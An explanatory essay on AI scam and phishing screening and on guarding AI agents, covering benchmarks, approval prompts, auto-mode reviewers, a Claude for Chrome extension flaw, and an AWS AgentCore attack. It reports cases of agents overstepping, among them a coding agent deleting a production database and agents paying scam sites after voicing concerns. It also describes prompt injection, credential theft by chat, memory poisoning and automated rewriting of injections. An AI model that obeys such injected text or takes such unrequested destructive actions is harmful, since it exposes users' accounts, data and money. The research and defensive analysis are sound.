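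Meta told the states that it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool. A strict check will stop thieves who give their own email address, but it will also turn away owners who have lost access to their old email. To help those owners safely, Meta will need another proof of identity that a stranger with a VPN cannot supply.

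## Assistants that screen scams and phishing for their users

Meta's support assistant gave thieves access to accounts because the system behind it could not distinguish an account's owner from a stranger. An assistant that screens its own user's messages has an easier task, since its user is already identified and it only has to assess the sender. It can read every message in full, at any hour, and compare links with the real company's address. It can also protect people who would never take precautions themselves, if their phone maker or mail provider turns it on for them.

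### How often people miss phishing

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails into phishing and genuine. They recognised 74.7 per cent of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2 per cent of the genuine ones. People probably do worse at work, where nobody is asking them to look for phishing.

Tailored messages are harder to recognise. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails written by a language model from people's public social media data. On average, participants rated them slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. Another group rated real phishing emails from an industry archive clearly more suspicious than genuine mail. Reuters reporters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, and about 11 per cent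 of the volunteers clicked.

Teaching people to be careful has had disappointing results. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing links. In a Dutch experiment reported in *Hoe veilig gedragen wij ons online* (van ’t Hoff-de Goede, van der Kleij and colleagues, 2019), more than 20 per cent of respondents clicked on a phishing link or copied it into their browser. Respondents who knew more about security chose weak passwords more often than those who knew less.

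### Scam Detection on Android phones

Google launched AI scam detection for text messages and phone calls in 2025. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that it looks for scams that develop over a conversation, such as a job offer that ends in a request for money. Older spam filters mostly check a message or call before the conversation starts.

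In the Google Messages app, Scam Detection is on by default and reads texts from people who are not in the user's contacts. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it displays a warning, and the user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. Scam Detection also analyses what unknown callers say during phone calls. If a caller asks for payment in gift cards, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Call detection is off by default, so it protects only people who turn it on.

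The models run on the phone. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model, checks calls on the Pixel 9 and later Pixel phones, while older phones use simpler models. Google says conversations stay on the phone unless the user reports one. The Stack adds that Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam.

None of these announcements gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, though Google warns on its help page that the feature cannot detect every scam call. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total counts everything Android blocked or flagged as possible spam or scams, so wrongly flagging more genuine messages would increase it.

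The same announcement describes a user who got a call from someone who seemed to be from his bank and knew his name and address. The warning made him pause, and he hung up and checked his banking app, which showed no fraudulent charge. One satisfied user's story doesn't show how accurate the warnings are, but in this case the software raised the doubt and the user checked the facts and made the decision.

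Some of Android's other protections work without judging what a caller says. In May 2025 Google announced a pilot with three British banks in which the phone warns a user who opens her banking app while sharing her screen with an unknown caller, and lets her end the call with one tap. Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, add that Android blocks certain risky actions during a call, such as installing untrusted apps. These blocks work even if the caller has persuaded the user to ignore warnings.

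### How well models recognise phishing

Published tests of language models report catch rates and false alarms, and the results depend heavily on how the model is set up. Litvak gave 11 models the same 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, under ten different sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1 per cent of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97 per cent when they put efficiency first. It caught 93.7 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent, when it was told to look at particular signs, above all whether the sender's address matched the links.

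These rates are better than those of the 30 people in NEST-Phish, but Litvak used different emails, which suited the method. In 98.4 per cent of the genuine emails, the sender and the link had the same domain, whereas real companies often link to outside services. The method also missed up to half of the phishing emails it would otherwise have caught when the phisher had registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. Litvak considers only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions attractive for practical use once false alarms are counted against them.

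An assistant's address check is more reliable when it compares the sender's address with that of the user's real bank, which a phisher can't match. If it only compares the sender's address with the link in the message, a phisher can pass the check by making the two match. Similarly, in Zscaler's DeBank test, no model trusted the fake site when it could also see the genuine one.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false warnings, because most email is genuine. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 caught 88.9 per cent of English phishing emails with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, but a third of its alarms were false. At the same rates, an inbox with 1,000 genuine emails and five phishing ones would get about 24 false alarms and four or five correct ones. Users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. On Bangla emails,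 the model's false-alarm rate was 30.6 per cent. The catch rates are very uncertain, since the percentages fit a test with only nine phishing emails and 170 genuine ones.

Google skips conversations with known contacts, which presumably keeps false alarms down. But an assistant with the same rule would also skip a message that a thief sent from a friend's hijacked Instagram account.

Old test emails can also make a model look better than it is. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that six email agents caught every phishing email from public collections and obeyed none of them. Much of that mail dates from the 2000s, and the models may have seen it in training. The researchers then used the agents' responses to develop more persuasive emails and tried these on nine other agents. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10 per cent of the emails and complied with more than 45 per cent,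 for example by drafting a reply that gave away a secret. Most of the others were much safer. Among the original six, Claude Sonnet 5 caught all the adapted emails, whichever agent they were adapted to.

The rates for the original six seem to be based on about a dozen phishing emails per combination, so small differences between agents mean little. "Detection" also includes archiving or ignoring an email, which an agent might do without suspecting anything. Still, the gap between the old and new emails is far too large to dismiss.

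### What earlier security software did for its owners

Even a guardian that recognises most scams may not reduce the number of victims. Criminologists have studied whether earlier digital guardians, such as antivirus software, did so, and the results are mostly discouraging. Leukfeldt and Yar found that technical guardianship had almost no effect on whether people became victims of six kinds of cybercrime. The effect of people's own guardianship varied by crime, while visibility to offenders clearly played a role.

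*Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting* (Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig, 2010) supports the part of the theory about exposure. In a survey of 922 adults in Florida from 2004 and 2005, buying things from websites almost quadrupled the odds of being targeted by fraudsters online (an increase of 290 per cent). But only 3 per cent of respondents, or about 28 people, reported being targeted, which does not mean they lost money.

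Parti's *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims* (2023) found that, among 2,589 Americans surveyed in October 2020, fraud victims used more protective measures than non-victims. The measures were using antivirus software or a firewall, covering a webcam, paying for identity theft monitoring and freezing credit. The difference appeared both among people under 55 and among older people.

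The definition of a victim is one reason for caution. Most of the questions asked whether a scammer had approached the respondent, for instance with an email asking her to verify personal information, and one yes was enough to count as a victim. Parti also mentions a screening question about financial loss, but 48 per cent of the sample counted as victims, which looks more like the share scammers had contacted than the share who had lost money.

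The other problem is that a cross-sectional survey records protection and crime at a single moment, so it can't easily show which came first. Suppose 1,000 people have no security software, and 100 of them fall for a scam in the spring. Then 60 of the victims and 90 of the other 900 people buy it. In an autumn survey, 60 per cent of victims would have the software, compared with 10 per cent of non-victims. It would look as if the software attracted fraud, even though nobody had it when the frauds took place and it might stop every scam from then on.

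Something like this seems to have happened in Parti's sample, where victims, especially younger ones, reported adopting more measures because of an earlier crime. Parti also cites a 2015 study by Reyns, who found that people with antivirus software were more likely to be victims and suggested that some had installed it afterwards. The link could also arise because people who spend more time online meet more scammers and own more software, or because the software tells them about attacks they would otherwise have missed. Van ’t Hoff-de Goede, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Does protection motivation predict self-protective online behaviour*, found that people often overestimate how safely they behave, which makes surveys of precautions even less reliable.

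A better design measures behaviour first and victimization later. Van 't Hoff-de Goede, van de Weijer and Leukfeldt (2024), in *Explaining cybercrime victimization using a longitudinal population-based survey experiment*, observed how 1,886 people chose passwords, shared personal information and handled phishing emails, and asked a year later whether they had become victims. Few of the behaviours were related to the odds of victimization. Measuring behaviour after the crime therefore can't fully explain the weak results, though a study of this size could miss a moderate effect on any one crime. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a survey in Virginia, did find that protective measures influenced how exposure to offenders affected people, but it too called for data that follow the same people over time.

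Human guardians have not clearly done better. In *The effects of risky behaviors and social factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025) surveyed older Americans who had responded to mail scams and found that living with others had no effect on how often they were victims. Because everyone in the sample had already responded to a scam, the study can't show whether having a relative at home keeps someone from responding to a first one.

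These results are weak evidence against AI screening, because antivirus software looks for malicious programs and can do little when a caller persuades someone to send money. Scam Detection monitors the conversation itself. But the survey that Google offers as evidence has the same flaw as the older ones. Google and the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 5,000 smartphone users in the United States, Brazil and India, and Farafonova and colleagues report that Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to have received no scam texts in the previous week. Scammers may text iPhone owners more often. To find out whether the feature prevents losses, Google could switch it on for a random half of a group of users and compare how much money each half loses.

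### When the assistant also acts

Scam Detection leaves the decision to the phone's owner. Litvak points out that a mistake has different consequences when the AI system makes the decision itself. A user may still notice a phishing email that an AI adviser missed, but an agent that misses one may enter the password straight away. False alarms also do more harm when an agent decides, because a user can dismiss an unnecessary warning in a few seconds, while an agent that wrongly refuses to pay a bill leaves it unpaid.

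*DECEPTICON* (2025) gave 200 people and several agents the same tasks on web pages containing dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription box that is already ticked. The people were not told about the dark patterns. The designs worked on people in 31.0 per cent of tasks on pages made for the test and 33.4 per cent on pages from real sites. They worked on agents more than 70 per cent of the time, and larger models that reasoned more did worse.

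*SusBench* (2025) found almost no gap between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5 per cent of the dark patterns, and the best of five agents, which ran on GPT-5, avoided 68.3 per cent. The two studies may disagree because they used different pages and agents. Dark patterns are also not the same as fraud, but neither study gives a reason to expect that an agent doing chores on the web will resist manipulation better than its user would.

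In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as advisers and as agents on the same scam sites. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, along with 53 genuine sites. In one experiment, the user gave the model an ordinary task, such as booking a rental. In the other, the user asked it to look around the site and say whether it was a scam. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as making the payment, even if it also warned the user.

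| Model | Deceived during an ordinary task | Scam sites recognised when asked | Genuine sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

A model's ability to recognise scams when asked poorly predicted how safe it was as an agent. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams when asked but was among the models least often deceived during tasks. When the user asked, the models recognised 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them during a task. In 45 per cent of the 492 deceptions, the agent noted a specific risk and went ahead anyway. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents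 that went ahead despite raising a concern mostly cited the user's request as their reason.

The results may not carry over exactly to live scam sites. Real frauds often become apparent only after payment, so Wu and colleagues made sure that a sign of fraud appeared before the final step, and had to add one on about half the sites. That probably makes the models look like better advisers than they are. Several of the models were also their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and the study had no human comparison group.

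The best evidence that an agent can use what it knows about scams comes from Wu and colleagues, who added one sentence to the request, warning the agent that some websites may be scams and telling it to check before paying or sharing details. Scams had deceived the three models they tried this on in about 25 per cent of tasks, and the added sentence cut that by 24 percentage points. The models also completed 3 points fewer of the genuine tasks. Telling them that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. However, the added sentence named the exact danger in the test, and a user who expects her assistant to watch for scams may not think to include it.

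### Teaching agents to check before they act

Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, argues that short written guidance can help agents with passwords avoid scams. 1Password gave eight models simulated access to an inbox, a browser and a password vault, and ran each one through 30 office scenarios three times. The models made 287 critical errors, such as entering a password on a fake login page. The number fell to ten after they read 1,200 words of general security advice.

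The order of an agent's steps matters. Without the advice, Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model in that condition, opened a link to a shared document, submitted the user's password, and only then pointed out that the address imitated the company's real one. The advice includes a rule to examine the domain before opening a link. With the advice, the model warned the user about the link and did not open it.

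1Password wrote both the advice and the test, and it sells a product that stores the passwords agents use. Meller says the advice also works against threats it does not mention, but does not report how often the advice made models refuse genuine requests. Meller calls the results preliminary and does not yet consider it safe to let agents sign in to accounts.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on fake login requests paired with genuine ones from the same fictional services, to measure how much caution about phishing also interferes with legitimate logins. When the user gave an address and asked the agent to log in, the models leaked account information in 19.9 to 76.7 per cent of the phishing cases. In ScamWorld, agents gave up credentials, card details or wallet access in only 2 per cent of the scams that asked for them. A direct request to log in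 may make an agent less suspicious of the address.

When the agents only had to sort an inbox, they leaked less but completed fewer genuine logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2 to 1.8 per cent, while its failure rate on genuine requests rose from 6.6 to 88.3 per cent. Some of those failures may have been sensible, since the user had not asked it to log in. The drawback is clearer when the user did ask, because a cautiously worded request reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks by 50.5 percentage points and the genuine logins it completed by 46.9 points.

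Giving the agent something to check worked better than telling it to be careful. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the service's official domain and told it to compare this with the link, leaks fell from 71.9 to 22.4 per cent, and the model completed more genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. But models often checked only the domain name. Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4 per cent of cases when the domain was misspelled, but in 90.6 per cent when the domain was right and the connection was unencrypted. Someone else on the network could read a password sent over such a connection.

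An agent that avoids the fake page may still leave the user's task undone. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues sent phishing messages about tasks that the user needed to complete, and the agent could find the genuine address in its stored records or an earlier email. The most successful model, GPT-5-mini, logged in safely at the genuine site in only 27.7 per cent of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never completed the task. An assistant that only warns can leave the login to its user, who can open the bank's own app, as the man with the suspicious caller did.

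## Approval prompts and permission limits: who guards the agent

An agent may recognise a risk and go ahead anyway, as many did in ScamWorld, so it may need something else to stop it. The user can insist on approving each action. The agent's maker can screen what the agent reads, or have a program review what it is about to do. A platform, such as a cloud service or a bank, can refuse certain requests from any agent.

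### How carefully people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If three requests in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

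To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers in the study had nothing to lose from a mistake, and a developer working on her own code may check commands more carefully. Anthropic also sells a product that is more useful when it asks for approval less often. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 per cent of them.

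Many people also turn off approval prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of agent autonomy, in which new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. According to Blockchain News, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from checking every step in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it. That may work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but the money may be gone before a user can interrupt a payment.

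Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. According to a passage of the study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to a preference they already had. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off by mid-2026, and 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

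Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that human approval fails quickly because people stop paying attention. An inattentive approver also doesn't deter attackers the way Elffers's inattentive residents do, because someone who hides instructions in an email loses almost nothing if the approver refuses.

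### Claude for Chrome and "Act without asking"

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Another extension in the same browser could start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, as if the user had asked for it. By default, Claude still asked the user to approve the task, but if she had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without a prompt (The Hacker News, 2026).

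TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* gives a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 with the default settings and 9.6 with automatic execution. The software flaw was the same in both cases, but the score rose because the user had removed the approval step, which was the last barrier between the forged request and her mailbox.

The barrier's protection depended on whether she would have read the request. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns that a victim might see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission prompt. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* reports Zenity's similar concern that users get used to granting permission without checking the details. Still, a request to read her mail when she has asked for nothing is easier to notice than one bad command among fifty good ones.

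Anthropic had already restricted which tasks other extensions could request, but not who could make the requests. It closed Manifold's reports as resolved, but The Hacker News examined the current version itself and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July. Turning off "Act without asking" restored the approval step, but only Anthropic could remove the flaw.

### An approver that never sees the attacker's text

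Anthropic addresses inattentive approval with auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A language model reviews each action that could do real damage and allows or blocks it. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user for approval.

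The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the commands the agent is about to run, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages, files and emails the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in that material cannot reach it directly. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the user's stored secrets to a web address. The reviewing model receives only the agent's command to send the secrets to an outsider, which the user never requested, and can block it without access to the file. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

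Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a reliable record. The forged plumber's invoice could get through for the same reason. The user has asked the agent to pay her bills, and the forged account number looks no more suspicious than the plumber's real one. To catch the fraud, the reviewer would need the account number from last year's invoice.

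Auto mode blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), far more than the testers did. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so also requiring their approval would hardly have helped. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

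Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, with and without an automated reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03 per cent of trials with full access and in 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's reviewer, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Anthropic's latest models at the time did so in 0.09 per cent of trials without a reviewer and in none with auto mode. Nearly all of Anthropic's good result therefore comes from the models' own resistance, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. The test is weaker evidence for comparing the two companies, because it left out the safeguards in their browser extensions.

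Auto mode shifts most of the work of guarding the agent from the user to Anthropic. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

A reviewing model can make mistakes, as can the agent it reviews. Microsoft calls defences of this kind probabilistic and rule-based ones deterministic, while Zenity calls them soft and hard boundaries. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* quotes Zenity's Michael Bargury calling the soft kind "an imaginary boundary". That is too dismissive of a reviewer that stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands, but a hard boundary has the advantage that an attacker can't get past it by persuasion.

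Platforms can issue tokens that permit only a few actions and expire quickly. A token that can read mail but not send it prevents a hijacked assistant from emailing the user's colleagues, and a thief who copies a token has to use it before it expires. Short lifetimes did little to stop the Drift thieves, who could renew their tokens, and they do little against fast damage. NHI Mgmt Group's *System prompts are not security controls in AI agent governance* describes an accident at PocketOS, where a Cursor coding agent found a token with excessive permissions and deleted a production database in nine seconds. Removing the token's permission to delete would have prevented this, but a one-hour expiry would not have.

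The drawback of narrow permissions is that someone has to predict what the agent will need. Anthropic similarly considers its sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A user interrupted several times a day to grant another permission may end up granting all of them.

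Logged-out browsing gives the agent a browser session without the user's cookies. The maker has to offer this mode, and the user usually has to choose it. In this mode, a hijacked agent can't open the user's mailbox or copy data from their GitHub account, as the agents in LayerX's test did. But this protects only what is behind a login. Comet could open files on the user's disk without any cookies, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could still pay $3 for a fake licence. A logged-out agent can compare prices or read documentation nearly as well as a logged-in one, but it can't answer email.

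For tasks that need a login, a password manager can enter the password directly into the page without showing it to the model, so the model can't leak it. The manager would also withhold the password from a false login page like those in LoginTrap, because the address would not match. The main drawback is some inconvenience on sites that have moved their login page to a new address. But hiding the password does not protect an account that the browser is already logged in to, such as the 1Password vault in Zenity's attack.

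A spending cap limits the loss from any deception, including ones nobody has thought of. The card issuer or payment service is the best place to enforce it, since a hijacked agent can't change a limit it has no access to. With a limit of $20 per purchase, 100 fake licences at $3 each would still cost the user $300, while a monthly limit of $50 would stop the payments after 16. But a low monthly limit would also stop the agent from booking a flight. A signed mandate or the bank's own settings could instead restrict payments to suppliers the user has paid before. This would block the fake licence and the forged invoice without limiting the size of a genuine bill, but it would not help with a first purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

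The most thorough separation divides the agent in two. One model reads the invoice but has no tools and can only fill in a form with the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. Ordinary code compares the form with earlier payments, and the part that can pay never sees the invoice. An attacker could still get a false number into the form, but he couldn't make the agent search the user's files or email her contacts. This separation also makes the agent less flexible. If a colleague's email asks the user to move a meeting and book a larger room, she may well want her assistant to do both, but a system that treats every email only as data can't.

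### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: permissions that reached every agent

AWS also runs agents for other companies on a platform called Bedrock AgentCore. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack in which a conversation with one publicly available agent could expose all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region (one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its service). *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the attack worked.

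Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which should isolate it from the others. Inside the machine, a service supplies the agent with temporary credentials. Zenity built a simple agent that could make web requests and asked it in a chat to fetch those credentials and send them to Zenity's server. The agent did so, and the credentials also worked from outside the platform.

The agent's role, the set of permissions that AWS attaches to it, determined what a thief could do with them. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the region, so Zenity could list the other agents, download their source code, call internal agents, read private conversations, and fetch the keys to connected services. A narrow role written for that one agent would have limited the damage to that agent.

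Zenity also changed other agents' long-term memory, adding a command to visit an attacker's web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the false memory remained, and employees would have kept talking to what looked like their company's usual assistant.

AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. A spokesperson called the behaviour "expected and documented", and AWS closed Zenity's first report as "informative". That position has some merit, because customers could always write a narrower role. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* notes that AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as meant for development and testing. But a company setting up its first agent is likely to accept whatever the setup program creates. Unit 42 had separately found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created permissions for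 the whole account, which made setup easier but less secure.

In February 2026 AWS made the credentials harder to obtain for newly deployed agents. Zenity had reported the broad default role on 12 January and found it unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had narrowed it, so that an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch stored secrets. These changes probably caused customers very little inconvenience, since few public chat agents need to read what employees have told a different agent.

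### Filters for what agents read

Filters look for hostile instructions before the agent acts on them, so they need no change to its permissions. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on instructions injected into real websites. The researchers, from Perplexity and two American universities, took 32,187 injections word for word from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and added 6,488 from an earlier collection. They also made a copy of each page without its injection, so a detector couldn't succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

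The researchers asked general models to look for injections and compared them with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on part of the collection. The table shows results for pages in HTML. Half the pages contained an injection, so the catch rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures.

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
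| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

The small detector did best, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test. Its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4 per cent when it read the pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. The collection also leaves out the hardest cases, because it includes a page only if an existing classifier or a list of text patterns flagged it and language models then mostly agreed that it contained an injection. An email like Aim's, written to pass as an ordinary request, might have been missed at both stages.

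Even 1.4 per cent is a high false-alarm rate for a browser agent. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about one public page in 124,000. At that rate, the detector would flag almost 1,700 harmless pages for every real injection. The true number may be lower, since the harmless pages in the test were copies of pages that had looked suspicious, but a filter that blocked every page it flagged would still disrupt the agent's work every day. Adding a warning for the agent, as Anthropic's filter does, makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but the agent has to heed the warning. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection during a task.

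Attackers can also revise their wording. Chen and colleagues built a program that used the agent's responses to rewrite failed injections. Injections that had originally worked on only a few per cent of tasks succeeded 78.79 per cent of the time on average once rewritten, and 95.41 per cent in the worst case.

That result supports Google's view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Google uses several layers of defence in Workspace, its office software. It trains the Gemini model to ignore instructions in documents, and uses other models to detect them. It also removes dangerous links, asks the user to confirm some actions, and restricts which tools the assistant may use in combination. When someone finds a new attack, Google generates variants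 of it and retrains its detectors on them. Until that is done, it can change the fixed rules, which is much faster than retraining.

Google tests each defence by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail with the defence on and off. That is the right comparison, but Gavish gives no success rates, so customers can't judge how much each layer adds. Some layers also need more frequent repair than others. A detector has to keep up with new wordings, while a rule that a mail assistant can't transfer money works whatever the wording.

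### Should platforms set the limits?

One reason to rely on place managers is that users approve nearly everything, turn off approval prompts and keep the default settings, so advice to be more careful is unlikely to protect many of them. A platform can change the defaults for everyone at once, and its limits still hold when the agent's maker has made a mistake. Borah (2026) argues in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that patches fix bugs in a browser agent but don't reduce its authority, which attackers want to use.

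The objection to tight limits is that an agent is useful because of its authority. Without the ability to read mail, log in to accounts or spend money, it offers little more than an ordinary chatbot. Tight limits may also fail in practice. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue had been pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards switching off all checks, and Zenity observes that makers often relax hard limits under competitive pressure. Willison went further in a 2025 note, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, writing that he expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely.

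The reply is strong for an agent with an open-ended job. A browser agent that may have to visit any site, read any message and use any account can't work under narrow limits, and Willison's doubt about such products still seems reasonable. But the reply is weak against limits on things the agent doesn't need. For example, customer service agents were no less useful after AWS stopped them from reading other agents' conversations.

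Place managers don't always act, which is a harder problem for the case. AWS took more than five months to narrow a role that it regarded as working properly, and Anthropic closed reports of a flaw that was still there in July. Neither company would necessarily have borne the loss if a thief had exploited the role or the flaw. Banks have been quicker to restrict outside agents, though they also have a financial motive.

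The limits could be fairly loose for the user who pays her week's bills through an assistant. Her bank could let the assistant pay any supplier at an account she has paid before, up to a monthly total, and ask her only about a new account, showing the old number beside the new one. She might get one question a month instead of dozens a day. She might still approve a forged account, since even the testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands, but she would at least see that the account number had changed, which is the one sign of the fraud.
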